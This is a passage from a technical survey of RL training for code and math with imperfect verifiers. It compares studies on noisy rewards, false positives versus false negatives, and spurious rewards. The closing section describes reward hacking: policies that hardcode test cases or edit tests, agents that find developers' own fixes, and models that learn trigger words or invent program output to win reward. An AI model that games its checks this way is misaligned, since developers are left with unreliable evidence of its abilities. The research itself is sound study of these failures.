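Rad and colleagues tested their predictions by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems. They ran each program against its tests, then flipped some of the verdicts at random to set both error rates. The table shows pass@1 on 594 validation problems after two passes through the training data, averaged over five runs per setting. Before training, the model scored about 12.8%.

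| *J* | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Pass@1 | Change from untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 points |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% | −12.6 |

The direction of change matches the theory, although the two rows at 0.3 show that the type of error matters as well as *J*. The size of the gain is also roughly proportional to *J*. A *J* of 0.7 kept 73% of the gain from perfect verdicts, and a *J* of 0.3 kept between 23% and 40%. A developer with a fixed training budget would therefore have ended up with a worse model by using a noisy verifier. The noisy runs might have caught up with more training, but Rad and colleagues stopped after 1,410 steps.

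The collapse at −0.1 is much faster than the equation suggests, since a *J* so close to zero should move the policy slowly in either direction. Rad and colleagues mention one possible cause, which is that a failing model may write answers that exceed the length limit. The software gives these a reward of zero, which adds false negatives and lowers *J* further.

### Up to 30% noise on short exercises

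Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found much smaller losses. They trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on 374 MBPP exercises, each with three tests, and sampled a group of 16 rollouts per exercise. In their main experiment, each time an exercise came up, there was a fixed probability that they flipped all the test results for the entire group.

The score is the average share of tests passed on 90 validation exercises, with a penalty of 0.25 for an answer that contains no code block. It gives partial credit, so it is a more lenient measure than pass@1. Each figure is the average of two evaluations near the end of training.

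| Groups flipped | *J* | Runs | Score | Difference from clean training, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 4 | 0.890 | |
| 5% | 0.9 | 3 | 0.882 | −0.8 (−4.3 to +2.7) |
| 10% | 0.8 | 6 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−3.0 to +1.8) |
| 15% | 0.7 | 4 | 0.885 | −0.5 (−2.7 to +1.7) |
| 20% | 0.6 | 4 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−2.9 to +1.8) |
| 25% | 0.5 | 4 | 0.876 | −1.4 (−3.5 to +0.8) |
| 30% | 0.4 | 4 | 0.870 | −2.0 (−4.2 to +0.2) |
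| 40% | 0.2 | 4 | 0.806 | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |
| 50% | 0.0 | 4 | 0.355 | −53.5 (−107.3 to +0.3) |

The average loss stays within 1 point up to 20% noise and reaches 2 points at 30%. The intervals include a loss of nearly 3 points at 20% noise and no loss at 30%. They also cover only the variation between training runs on the same 90 exercises, so results on new exercises would be even less certain. Plesner and colleagues chose which runs and evaluations to compare after training.

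Even so, the untrained model scored 0.487, so a policy that lost 2 points at a *J* of 0.4 still kept about 95% of its gain, far more than in Rad and colleagues' experiment at similar values. Longer training is a likely reason. The published settings work out to about 33 passes through the exercises, compared with two for Rad and colleagues, which gave the policy many more chances to average out the flips. This fits the prediction that noise mainly slows learning.

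Part of the improvement may also come from learning to finish answers within the length limit, which Qwen3 8B often failed to do before training. Plesner and colleagues never flipped the penalty for a missing code block, so even a very noisy run taught the model to finish. They could not separate this effect from better programming, and the experiment may therefore overstate how much programming skill the model gains from noisy training.

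Their pass@k figures come from only two or three runs per setting. At 40% noise, the best pass@1 fell from 81.4% to 75.6%, while pass@16 stayed at 89.4%. The policy could still solve the same share of exercises within 16 attempts but was less reliable on the first.

Plesner and colleagues also tried other models. GLM4 9B finished at 0.895 with 10% noise and 0.884 without, averaged over three runs each. Llama 3.1 8B showed no clear pattern, partly because its score fell well below its peak even in training without noise. On multiple-choice science questions, Qwen3 8B peaked at about 0.60 at noise levels of 0%, 5% and 30%, with one run each.

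### Why flipping a whole group does less harm

The test results for one exercise form a grid, with a row for each rollout and a column for each test. Plesner and colleagues compared four ways of flipping 10% of the entries: each entry separately, whole rows, whole columns, or the entire grid. All four have the same error rates and *J*. The table gives final scores, with the number of runs in brackets.

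| What flips together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean training) | 0.884 (4) | 0.884 (3) |
| The entire group | 0.883 (6) | 0.895 (3) |
| One test, for every rollout | 0.881 (2) | 0.869 (1) |
| All tests, for one rollout | 0.863 (2) | 0.835 (1) |
| A single result | 0.852 (2) | 0.864 (1) |

For both models, errors shared by a whole group of rollouts did less damage than errors that affected individual rollouts separately, though most of the figures come from one or two runs.

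The reason lies in how GRPO compares rollouts. In the earlier group of eight, the two correct programs had advantages of +1.73 and the six wrong ones −0.58. Flipping the entire group turns these into −1.73 and +0.58, so that update points in exactly the wrong direction. But at 10% noise, nine groups in ten are untouched, and the average advantage is

$$(1-0.1)A + 0.1(-A) = 0.8A$$

The comparison between rollouts keeps its shape and loses a fifth of its strength.

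Flipping rollouts separately puts errors in far more groups. If each of a group's 16 rollouts has a 10% chance of being flipped, only about 19% of groups have no errors. If one wrong program in the group of eight passes by mistake, it gets the same advantage as the two correct ones, whose advantage drops from +1.73 to +1.29.

Flipping one verdict and flipping the whole group differ most when all the rollouts deserve the same reward, which is common. If all eight programs are wrong, GRPO should learn nothing. Flipping all eight verdicts doesn't change that, because the rewards are still equal, but flipping one gives that program an advantage of +2.65.

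Separate flips also weaken the average signal more, because they increase the standard deviation. For pass-or-fail rewards and a policy that is right 90% of the time, El Mansouri and colleagues' formula puts the average signal at 0.62 times its noise-free value at 10% noise, compared with 0.8 times for whole-group flips.

Real errors fit neither pattern exactly. A faulty test affects every rollout that reaches it, much like flipping a column, but it produces the same error each time the problem comes up. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time and note that their experiments do not model such persistent errors.

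### Larger losses at the same *J*

El Mansouri and colleagues flipped verdicts separately for each rollout on mathematics problems and found losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points. They used a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation. One of their settings, with a false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 20%, has a *J* of 0.7, so it can be compared with the code experiments.

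| Study | Task | Model | Loss at *J* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues | Short Python exercises | Qwen3 8B | 0.5 points |
| Rad and colleagues | Python problems | Qwen2.5-3B | 2.2 |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Grade-school mathematics | Qwen3-0.6B | 4.9 |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Grade-school mathematics | Llama-3.2-1B | 5.9 |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Competition mathematics | Llama-3.2-3B | 1.8 |
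| El Mansouri and colleagues | Competition mathematics | Qwen3-1.7B | 9.2 |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Competition mathematics | Qwen3-4B | 12.8 |

*J* alone does not predict the loss, and neither does model size, since the 4B model lost the most on competition mathematics. The training setup explains some of the variation. Gupta and Joshi point out that El Mansouri and colleagues trained for a fixed number of passes, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model and without GRPO's usual clipping. In a short check, restoring the clipping raised the noisy model's score by about 6 points.

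The drift penalty also matters in theory, because with it noise affects where training ends as well as how fast it gets there. Training stops improving when the reward's push balances the penalty's pull, and noise weakens the push, so training reaches that balance sooner. El Mansouri and colleagues proved that, with the penalty, the noisy endpoint is always worse than the clean one. Rad and colleagues' equations also have a balance point when they include the penalty, but Rad and colleagues set the penalty to zero in their experiments, as did Plesner and colleagues.

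The size of the effect depends on the strength of the penalty. If the starting model solves a problem 20% of the time and the penalty strength is 1, El Mansouri and colleagues' formula gives a final success rate of 68% for a perfect verifier and 41% for one with a *J* of 0.5 and equal error rates. If the strength is 0.04, both success rates round to 100%. A weak penalty therefore can't explain large losses by itself, and a limited training budget is the more likely cause.

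Some models also collapse at noise levels where the theory predicts only slower learning. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues, again in mathematics, that flipped rewards for whole questions. With rewards flipped on 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on the MATH-500 benchmark, compared with 75.9% without noise. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, even though *J* was still 0.4.

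### When the answer key repeats the model's own mistakes

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied errors that stay the same throughout training. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems whose answer key contained wrong answers that the model had written. When the key is wrong for a problem, the verifier always rejects the correct answer and rewards a mistake the model already tends to make. *J* is therefore negative for that problem, even if its average across the dataset is high, and longer training strengthens the mistake.

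When every answer in the key was wrong, the trained model scored lower than one trained on a correct key, by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME contest problems, and 8.5 on AMC problems. Smaller shares of wrong answers lowered scores less. With 10% wrong, the loss was 1.5 points, which is small enough to be chance. With half the answers wrong, models trained with several modified versions of GRPO, including some meant to handle noise, still scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below a model trained on a correct key.

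During training, the model earned about two and a half times as much reward from the wrong key as from the correct one, because it could easily reproduce its own mistakes. Reward was also higher with the worse verifier in Zhang's MBPP runs. When given several attempts, the model trained on wrong answers scored up to 6.1 points lower than the untrained model.

The source of the wrong answers also mattered. In another run, Zhu and Kang replaced the answer key with random numbers, and the model fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below its untrained level. The model could earn a reward only by matching a random number, so nearly every reward went to a wrong answer.

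Zhu and Kang's second experiment used natural errors and a task closer to programming, translating questions into database queries. The verifier runs the model's query and compares the result with that of a reference query. They checked 600 examples from BIRD, a public dataset, and had to correct 372 of them (62%). They then trained five models on the original and corrected versions. Training on the originals gave scores 5.7 to 12.1 points lower on a corrected benchmark.

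These models had between 32 billion and 685 billion parameters, far more than in most research on noisy rewards, so large models are evidently vulnerable to a bad answer key too. But 62% is an extreme error rate, and we can infer little from it about a test suite that gives 7% of its rewards to wrong programs, as the original MBPP tests did in Zhang's runs.

The closest equivalent in code to the errors Zhu and Kang found damaging is a test with a wrong expected output, especially one chosen by a vote among model-written solutions. If the policy makes the same mistakes as the models that voted, training on such tests could do similar damage. Missing tests, a common problem, should do less harm, since correct programs still earn their reward.

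### Gains from meaningless rewards

Some results seem to show that reward accuracy hardly matters. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on mathematics problems and assigned the rewards at random. The model's MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The first version of the paper also reported gains of 13.8 points from rewarding any answer in the right format and 24.1 points from rewarding wrong answers.

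Random rewards have a *J* of zero, so on average they should teach the policy nothing. The improvement must come from some other part of the training, and researchers disagree about which.

*Spurious Rewards* attributes the gains from random rewards to GRPO's clipping. If the clipping limit is 1.2 times a token's old probability, a token at 1% reaches the limit at 1.2%, but a token at 90% can never reach it, because its limit would be 108%. Random rewards can therefore raise common tokens more freely than rare ones, which strengthens habits the model learned in its original training. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, some of those habits happen to help with mathematics.

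*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues instead that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how widely the model spreads its choices and adds no useful information from the reward. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that the training makes Qwen models retrieve memorized answers. If Qwen2.5-Math-7B's original training data included benchmark problems, a higher score on them may not reflect better reasoning.

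*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the team behind the original result, describes a meaningless prompt that raised the same model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt without any training, nearly as much as training with random rewards did. Evidently the model could already achieve much of the improvement, and its untrained score was low partly because of how the researchers prompted it. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a similar criticism of several papers in this area, arguing that a trained model should at least outperform the untrained model with a better prompt.

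*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random rewards to find out what a model can already do. In one test, which trained an OLMo-2 model on strings of random tokens, the outcome depended sharply on whether a mathematics instruction accompanied the strings, even though the rewards contained no information about correctness in either case.

Zhu and Kang checked 20 of the supposedly wrong answers that Shao and colleagues rewarded and found that 8 were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but the original key listed only one, and other answers were equivalent to the key but in a different format. After a full check, Zhu and Kang removed 16.4% of the dataset. The gap between training on wrong and correct labels was 5 points in Shao and colleagues' experiment and 9 points in Zhu and Kang's, which used the cleaned data. The two experiments had somewhat different training settings,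 so removing the correct answers may not account for the entire change. Mislabeled answers also can't explain the gain from random rewards, which don't use an answer key.

A gain under a bad reward shows only that training changed the model in a useful way. To measure what accurate rewards contribute, researchers have to subtract the gain that the same model makes with uninformative ones. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, that leaves 7.7 of the 29.1 points. The team also reported that the gains from spurious rewards did not carry over to other model families. In the code experiments, uninformative rewards produced little or no gain. Rad and colleagues' random verdicts produced 0.6 of a possible 8.0 points, and in Plesner and colleagues' experiment, flipping half the groups left Qwen3 8B below its untrained score on average.

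## Is it worse to accept wrong programs or to reject correct ones?

Youden's *J* gives both error rates equal weight, so by that measure accepting another 10% of the wrong programs is as bad as rejecting another 10% of the correct ones. In practice, the two errors can affect GRPO very differently, and researchers disagree about which to fix first.

### One mistake in a group of eight

Take the earlier group of two correct programs and six wrong ones, and suppose the tests make a single mistake.

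| Verdicts | Advantages of the two correct programs | Advantages of the six wrong programs | Sum for the correct programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mistake | +1.73 and +1.73 | −0.58 each | 3.46 |
| One wrong program passes | +1.29 and +1.29 | +1.29 for that one, −0.77 for the rest | 2.58 |
| One correct program fails | +2.65 and −0.38 | −0.38 each | 2.27 |

Training reinforces a wrong program that passes as strongly as the two correct ones. A correct program that the verifier rejects drops from +1.73 to −0.38, so training discourages it like any other failure. The other correct program is then the group's only success, and training reinforces it more strongly, which makes up for part of the loss.

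The last column roughly measures how strongly the group favors correct code. One mistaken rejection lowers it by 1.20, more than the 0.88 for one mistaken acceptance. But the group has six wrong programs that might pass and only two correct ones that might fail. If both error rates are equal and small, mistaken acceptances happen three times as often and reduce the measure about 2.2 times as much in total.

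On a hard problem, perhaps only one of the eight programs is correct. If the tests reject it (a false negative), every reward is zero and the policy learns nothing from a rare success. If none of the eight is correct and the tests accept one anyway (a false positive), that program gets an advantage of +2.65 and is strongly reinforced, whereas a perfect verifier would have left the policy unchanged.

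Rejecting a correct program may do less harm than accepting a wrong one if the policy solves the problem again later and is rewarded then. But a test with a wrong expected output will reject correct programs every time.

On easy problems, the two mistakes have the opposite effects. If seven of eight programs are correct and the tests also accept the wrong one, all the rewards are equal and the policy learns nothing from the group. If all eight are correct and the tests reject one, that correct program gets an advantage of −2.65. Which mistake is worse therefore depends partly on how often the policy already solves the problem.

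### Two verifiers with the same *J*

The most direct comparison on code comes from the two settings with a *J* of 0.3 in Rad and colleagues' experiment. The strict verifier accepted no wrong programs but rejected 70% of the correct ones, while the lenient verifier accepted every correct program and 70% of the wrong ones.

The policy trained with the strict verifier reached 16.0% pass@1, and the one trained with the lenient verifier reached 14.6%. Their improvements were 40% and 23%, respectively, of the improvement from training with a perfect verifier. Rad and colleagues advise developers that "false positives are especially dangerous".

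Both scores are averages over five runs, but the published table doesn't give their spread. If these runs were about as noisy as Zhang's on MBPP, a gap of 1.3 points (before rounding) would be hard to attribute to chance.

The theory in the same paper offers an explanation. In a very large group, the average advantage of a correct program exceeds that of a wrong one by

$$\mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{correct}] - \mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{wrong}] = \frac{J}{\sigma_{\text{noisy}}}$$

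where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The two verifiers have the same *J* but a different σ. If 12.8% of the programs are correct, as before training, the strict verifier passes about 4% of all programs and the lenient one about 74%. Rewards vary less when nearly everything fails, so GRPO divides by a smaller number, and the strict verifier's signal is 2.3 times as strong.

With the groups of eight that Rad and colleagues used, this advantage is much smaller, because about 73% of the strict verifier's groups would contain no passing program at all. For a finite group, the formula becomes

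$$J \cdot \frac{\mathbb{E}[s]}{q(1-q)}$$

where *q* is the share of programs that pass and *s* is the standard deviation within the group, which is zero when all rewards are equal. By this formula, the strict verifier keeps 33% of the perfect verifier's signal and the lenient one 27%. That is the same order as in the experiment, though the calculation treats every problem as equally hard and looks only at the start of training.

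Rad and colleagues suggest a different theoretical explanation, but it seems to contradict their finding that false negatives do less harm. Their model predicts that, late in training, the share of wrong programs shrinks in proportion to 1/*t*² if the verifier has no false negatives, but only to 1/*t* if it has some. They present this as support for their finding, but it favors the lenient verifier, which has no false negatives.

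The prediction need not conflict with the experiment, because it describes a policy that already solves nearly everything, and the policy in the experiment never got above 21%. When almost every program is correct, a verifier with no false negatives rejects only a few, all of them wrong, and GRPO pushes hard against them. With even a modest false-negative rate, most of the programs it rejects are correct. The equation implies that the strict verifier gives the stronger signal of these two until the policy solves half its attempts, after which the lenient one does.

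### A recommendation that its authors withdrew

Plesner and colleagues also reported evidence for putting precision first. Instead of running the MBPP tests, they had a language model read each program and predict whether it would pass each test. They used these predictions as rewards to train Qwen3 8B, once with a 4-billion-parameter verifier and once with a 30-billion-parameter one. They then evaluated both trained models with the real tests.

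| Verifier during training | Peak validation score | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| 4B model | 0.704 | 1 |
| 30B model | 0.871 | 1 |
| Real tests | 0.900 | 4 |

Both models had a recall above 90%. The 4B model's recall was slightly higher than the 30B model's, but its precision was much lower, and it gave its policy higher rewards than the 30B model gave to a better policy. An early version of the paper concluded that developers should "increase the precision, even at the cost of decreasing the recall". The reasoning was that a policy exploits wrong programs that pass, whereas false negatives only make it look for other correct solutions, and most problems have many.

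The current version withdraws that advice. Each verifier had only one training run, and the two differed in more than their precision. Plesner and colleagues also measured each verifier's precision on programs from the policy it had trained, and precision falls when fewer programs are correct. The 4B model's low precision could therefore be a result of poor training, a cause of it, or both.

The early version had also called for a controlled experiment that varied the two error rates separately. The revision includes one, with a single run per setting, but it can't show which error is worse. For each group of rollouts, the software makes two independent random decisions. With probability *a*, it changes every failed test result in the group to a pass. With probability *b*, it changes every passed result to a failure. This can happen in three ways:

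- Neither change happens, with probability (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), and the advantages stay the same.
- Both happen, with probability *ab*. Every result flips, so every advantage changes sign.
- Only one happens. All the rollouts then have the same reward, and every advantage is zero.

Suppose the false positive rate *a* is 10% and the false negative rate *b* is 30%. The verifier then grades 63% of groups correctly, reverses the grades in 3%, and gives every program the same grade in 34%. Swapping the two rates, so that false positives are three times as common as false negatives, leaves these percentages unchanged. GRPO gets no training signal from a group in which every program passes or every program fails. With either set of rates, the average advantage is its error-free value multiplied by *J*, or 1 − *a* − *b*.

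The penalty for an answer without a code block breaks this symmetry only slightly, by at most about one part in 78,000 according to Plesner and colleagues' calculation. Such an answer scores −0.25 regardless of the test results, so it is further from a group of ones than from a group of zeros, but dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in scale. Any larger gap between two runs with swapped rates would come from chance.

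They now write that the results do not "establish that false positives are intrinsically more harmful". An experiment can find a difference between false positives and false negatives only if the verifier's errors affect some rollouts in a group but not others, as in the groups of eight above and in Rad and colleagues' design.

### The case for recall

The main evidence for fixing false negatives comes from mathematics, where a checker may reject a correct answer because of its notation. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, collected 226,000 answers that a common rule-based checker had rejected and had two language models grade them again. Both models judged 87,000 of the answers, or 38.5%, to be correct. The team reviewed 200 of these by hand and found only one mistake. (The 38.5% is a share of rejected answers, not a false-negative rate.)

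They then trained two 7-billion-parameter models with GRPO on 5,000 hard questions, sampling eight answers per question. Early in training, the checker found no correct answer for about 50% of the questions, while the language models' grading found none for only 35%. So on roughly 15% of the questions, the policy had produced at least one correct answer but learned nothing from it.

Xu and colleagues built TinyV, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, to recover these answers. It rechecks only the answers that the rule-based checker rejects, so it can overturn rejections but not acceptances. The table compares models trained with the checker alone to models trained with the checker and TinyV.

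| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B, checker alone | With TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, checker alone | With TinyV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.64% | 68.68% | 62.65% | 69.08% |
| MATH | 72.40% | 73.40% | 79.80% | 80.80% |
| AMC | 44.58% | 43.37% | 48.19% | 53.01% |
| Olympiad | 31.65% | 32.40% | 38.04% | 37.00% |
| Average | 51.82% | 54.46% | 57.17% | 59.97% |

Most of the average gain comes from HardVerify-Math, the team's own set of 250 questions with answers that are hard to check. Over the other three benchmarks, the average gain is only 0.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.6 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. If AMC has 83 questions, which is consistent with the percentages, Qwen2.5-7B got one fewer right and Qwen2.5-Math-7B got four more. The team also chose training questions on which false negatives had occurred, so the benefit would probably be smaller on an ordinary dataset.

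In the early version of their paper, Plesner and colleagues objected that Xu and colleagues had not reported false-positive rates, so a change in false positives might explain the improvement. That seems unlikely to me, because on any given set of answers TinyV can only add false positives, and it would be odd if those had helped. The experiment is reasonable evidence that repairing false negatives is useful, but it doesn't show how many extra false positives would cancel the benefit. Xu and colleagues' theoretical argument doesn't show this either, because they conclude that false negatives make the policy change less at each step but don't analyze false positives.

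The advice for mathematics may not carry over to code, because the verifiers make different mistakes. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers for mathematics have a precision of at least 99% and an average recall of 86% to 93%, so nearly all the room for improvement is in recall. Test suites more often err by accepting wrong programs. Still, low recall is a serious problem in some code datasets, such as the original CodeContests, whose tests reject most correct programs on thousands of problems.

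False negatives would be especially harmful if they were concentrated on hard problems, where correct programs are already rare. In Gupta and Joshi's survey, the verifier that became more lenient as the model writing the answers grew stronger rejected 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of its problems but only 0.6% in the easiest quarter. Test suites may not share this pattern. In He and colleagues' measurements on a 7B model's programs, the three contest suites accepted 90% to 100% of the correct programs at the highest difficulty, though these rates are based on very few correct programs.

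### Why precision, recall and *J* disagree

Suppose a developer has to choose between two test suites. The strict suite accepts 70% of correct programs and 2% of wrong ones. The lenient suite accepts 95% of correct programs and 20% of wrong ones. If the policy writes 1,000 programs and 100 are correct, the strict suite rewards 70 correct programs and 18 wrong ones, while the lenient suite rewards 95 correct programs and 180 wrong ones.

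The signal in the table below is the average advantage of a correct program minus that of a wrong one. The values come from the formula for finite groups, assuming groups of eight and random errors.

| Measure | Share of programs correct | Strict suite | Lenient suite | Perfect verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Any | 70% | 95% | 100% |
| *J* | Any | 0.68 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Precision | 10% | 80% | 35% | 100% |
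| Precision | 50% | 97% | 83% | 100% |
| Precision | 80% | 99% | 95% | 100% |
| GRPO signal | 10% | 1.61 | 1.49 | 2.33 |
| GRPO signal | 50% | 1.30 | 1.40 | 1.86 |
| GRPO signal | 80% | 1.27 | 1.58 | 2.11 |

In every case, recall and *J* are higher for the lenient suite and precision is higher for the strict one. The GRPO signal is higher for the strict suite when 10% of programs are correct, and for the lenient suite when 50% or 80% are. Recall does not count wrong programs, and precision does not count correct programs that the tests reject. *J* includes both error rates but weights them equally, even when the policy writes nine wrong programs for every correct one.

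Real verifiers can be this lopsided. Gupta and Joshi list a false-positive rate of 2.0% and a false-negative rate of 39.2% for AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics. They also list a language-model verifier that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. The two verifiers' rates come from different test sets, so they aren't directly comparable.

The ranking also depends on the training method. In the table, which suite gives the stronger signal depends on the difficulty of the problem because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. In variants that skip this step, the average signal is proportional to *J*, so the lenient suite would give the stronger signal at every level of difficulty. In filtered self-distillation, precision matters most if there are plenty of solutions to choose from. Zhou and colleagues found that the gain was nearly proportional to precision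 when the number of training solutions stayed the same. A strict suite can supply as many training solutions as a lenient one if the model writes more programs.

All of this assumes that errors are random. *J* is a much poorer guide when errors depend on something the policy can control. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) studied this on a relatively simple task with deliberately designed verifier errors. Some error patterns only delayed learning, while others made it level off or collapse, and neither the overall error rate nor *J* predicted which would happen. A rare false positive can become common if the policy learns to produce it. False negatives can't spread this way because training discourages whatever the verifier rejects, but they can steer the policy away from a good style of solution.

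Besides slowing training, false negatives can lower a model's final score. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Gupta and Joshi report that an OLMo model ended with a lower score when the verifier randomly rejected half of its correct answers.

A developer can sometimes avoid the trade-off. In Zhang's MBPP runs, the truly wrong programs were concentrated in a limited number of exercises. Fixing the test suites for those exercises would remove many false positives without the risk of more false negatives that comes from making the other suites stricter.

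### An experiment that would separate them

In Zhang's MBPP experiment, switching to the extra tests removed about 7 false positives and added up to 8 false negatives for every 100 programs that passed the original tests. The trained models ended up 0.2 points apart. The two errors may have done about equal harm here, or there may have been too few of either to matter.

The comparisons on contest problems are harder to interpret because most new test suites change both error rates at once, and nobody measured those rates on the programs the policy wrote.

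A better experiment could start with contest problems that accept several valid outputs and have reliable tests and checkers. Researchers could create false positives by removing the large inputs and special cases from the tests, and false negatives by keeping every input but replacing the checkers with a plain comparison against one stored answer. Both kinds of error occur in real datasets and stay the same each time the problem comes up.

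The researchers would adjust the two damaged suites to have the same *J* on the starting policy's programs, then train the same model on the same problems with each damaged suite and with the intact one. During training, they would need to measure each suite on both the current policy's programs and one fixed set of programs. The fixed set would avoid the problem with Plesner and colleagues' two verifiers, where a worse policy could make its own verifier look less precise.

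Five runs per suite would probably be enough to detect a gap as large as the one Rad and colleagues found, if the runs were no noisier than Zhang's. Training separately on problems that the policy solves about 10%, 50% and 80% of the time would test the theory's prediction that the better suite changes with difficulty. If the better suite does change, repeating the runs without dividing by the standard deviation would test whether that step is the reason. A matching set of runs with random errors, drawn separately for each rollout, would show how much of any difference comes from the policy learning which wrong programs pass.

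## When does the trained model exploit the verifier's mistakes?

A test suite that accepts a wrong program usually accepts it every time, so a policy could learn to write such programs for the reward. Zhang found no increase in the share of rewards that went to wrong programs in the MBPP runs. In other experiments, however, policies learned to pass almost all their tests while solving hardly any problems.

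### Honest mistakes and exploits

The wrong programs in the MBPP runs read as genuine attempts at the exercise. Zhang contrasts them with engineered exploits, which leave a visible trace, such as code that recognizes particular test inputs or an edit to the tests. Most research on cheating in code training concerns engineered exploits. Zhang says that Taufeeque and colleagues, who studied models that hardcode known test cases, mention honest mistakes only as something that "rarely occurs".

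An *exploitable error* is a false positive that the policy can learn to produce, on purpose or by habit. GRPO rewards both alike, so what matters for training is whether the policy writes more of a given kind of wrong program because it is rewarded. The slow nested-loop program from the AtCoder problem could become an exploitable error without any intent to cheat, because it passes TACO's tests and is much easier to find than the fast solution.

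A policy can earn an undeserved reward even when the verdict is right. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) examines agents that repair real software projects. If a project's history in the training environment includes later versions, an agent can find the developers' own fix and submit it. The tests rightly accept the correct patch, so the suite's precision does not fall, but training reinforces looking up the answer.

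### Four outcomes on an arithmetic task

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, by Egashira and colleagues at ETH Zurich, is the most systematic study of exploitable errors. The model had to add and subtract a few decimal numbers rather than write code, so the researchers could compute every correct answer and insert exactly the errors they wanted.

Besides random errors, they inserted systematic ones, which depend on something in the question or the response, such as a particular word, so the policy can learn to trigger or avoid them. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for up to 500 steps with the GRPO variant DAPO. Each step had 64 new questions with four responses each. The true reward followed one of four courses:

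- **Ideal.** The verifier makes practically no errors, and the policy learns as fast as it can.
- **Delay.** The policy learns more slowly but ends up at a similar level.
- **Plateau.** The policy improves, then levels off well below the ideal.
- **Collapse.** The policy gets worse, in some cases until it answers almost nothing correctly.

The table gives pass@1 on 500 new questions after training.

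| Verifier error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 20.6% | 16.2% | |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | Ideal |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
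| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

Qwen's score fell by 3.4 points when the verifier accepted half of all wrong answers at random. It fell by 85 points when the verifier accepted wrong answers only if they contained "python", because the policy could put that word in its answers.

The two trigger words had different effects because the policy learned a different way of answering with each one. With "Certainly", it opened with the word and then mostly did the sum properly. Soon nearly every response earned a reward, so the advantages shrank to zero and learning stopped. With "python", it wrote what looked like a Python program and then made up the program's output. Training rewarded the made-up numbers, and the policy lost the ability to do the sums.

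Systematic false negatives did much less damage. In an extreme case, the verifier rejected every answer written in English, which at first was almost all of them. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo padded its answers with repeated words that caused the language detector to misclassify them. Both models then learned the arithmetic, but later than usual.

The pattern held over three random seeds, and also for a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model that Egashira and colleagues trained for 250 steps.

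### Why a rare error can take over

To predict which triggers are dangerous, Egashira and colleagues define the *conditional advantage* of a trigger *t*. Take all the responses that contain the trigger, give each the advantage it would have under a perfect verifier, and average:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

Here *S_t* is the set of responses that contain *t*, and *A*\* is the true advantage. In the earlier group of two correct programs (+1.73 each) and six wrong ones (−0.58 each), a phrase that appears in both correct programs and one wrong one has a conditional advantage of about +0.96, and a phrase that appears only in wrong programs has one of −0.58. Conditional advantage measures whether a phrase tends to accompany right answers or wrong ones.

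They then trained OLMo with about 60 different three-word triggers, one run each. Four of them illustrate the result:

| Trigger | Share of responses before training | Conditional advantage | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

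Triggers that accompany correct answers spread along with them and cause a plateau. For triggers that accompany wrong answers, the starting frequency determines the outcome. "Let me verify" and "reason step by" have almost the same conditional advantage, but "let me verify" was half as common at the start and did almost no harm. With "reason step by", the policy ended up repeating its instructions over and over instead of answering.

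A short calculation suggests why frequency matters so much. Suppose that the policy solves a problem correctly with probability *h* and produces an accepted wrong answer with probability *x*, and that everything else fails. Both kinds of success earn the same reward and therefore the same advantage *A*. If we extend the simple model that Rad and colleagues used for random errors, the ratio of the two changes as

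$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{x}{h} = \eta A\,(x-h)$$

where η is the learning rate. GRPO reinforces each behavior in proportion to how often the policy samples it, so whichever kind of success is more common pulls further ahead. By this rule, an exploit dies out if correct answers outnumber it at the start and takes over if they do not.

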